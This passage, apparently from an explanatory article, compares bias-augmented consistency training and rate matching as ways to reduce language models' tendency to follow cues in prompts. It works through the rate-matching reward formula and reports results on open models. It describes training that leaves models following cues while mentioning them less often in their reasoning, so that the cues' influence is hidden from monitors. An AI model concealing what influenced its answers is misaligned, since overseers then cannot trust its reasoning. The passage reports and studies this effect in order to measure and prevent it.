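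They trained two open models on one kind of cue and tested them on six kinds, using very hard questions. To measure obfuscation, they looked only at questions where adding the cue had switched the model's answer to the cued one. BCT made both models mention the cue much less often on these questions, even for kinds of cue absent from training. Training on clean prompts alone did not have this effect. The drop may have been hard to see in older models, which rarely mentioned cues even before BCT. Chua and colleagues had checked 1,040 responses that followed a cue and found that GPT-3.5 mentioned a user's suggestion in only 4% of cases before BCT and never afterwards.

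Imran and colleagues' remedy is **rate matching**, which compares only how often the model does something, such as choosing the cued answer, and leaves the wording free. For each question the model writes 128 responses to the clean prompt and 128 to the cued one. Let p_ref and p be the shares of responses that give the cued answer. Each response to the cued prompt then gets the reward

−(p − p_ref)(T − p)

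where T is 1 if the response gives the cued answer and 0 if it doesn't. With p = 0.40 and p_ref = 0.05, a response that follows the cue gets −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and one that doesn't gets +0.14. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded responses more common, so p moves towards 0.05. Once the two rates agree, all rewards are zero.

BCT reduced cue following more than rate matching did on the trained cue. On the other cues, the two methods did equally well with Llama 3.1 8B. With GPT-OSS-20B, rate matching reduced following of these other cues, while BCT had no clear effect on average, mainly because it increased following of one kind of cue. Rate matching did not significantly reduce mentions of any untrained kind of cue in either model, but it did reduce mentions of the trained cue in GPT-OSS-20B, so it does not fully protect against losing these mentions. The reward can discourage mentions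 indirectly if responses that mention the cue are also the ones that follow it.

The method needed only 64 questions, compared with about 2,000 for BCT, but the model had to write 16,384 responses to them. Imran and colleagues also counted even indirect references as mentions, so a monitor who does not know what to look for might notice fewer. In Gupta and colleagues' comparison, rate matching weakened the influence of correct cues about as much as that of wrong ones, as did the other three methods, so it does not solve the problem of useful cues either.
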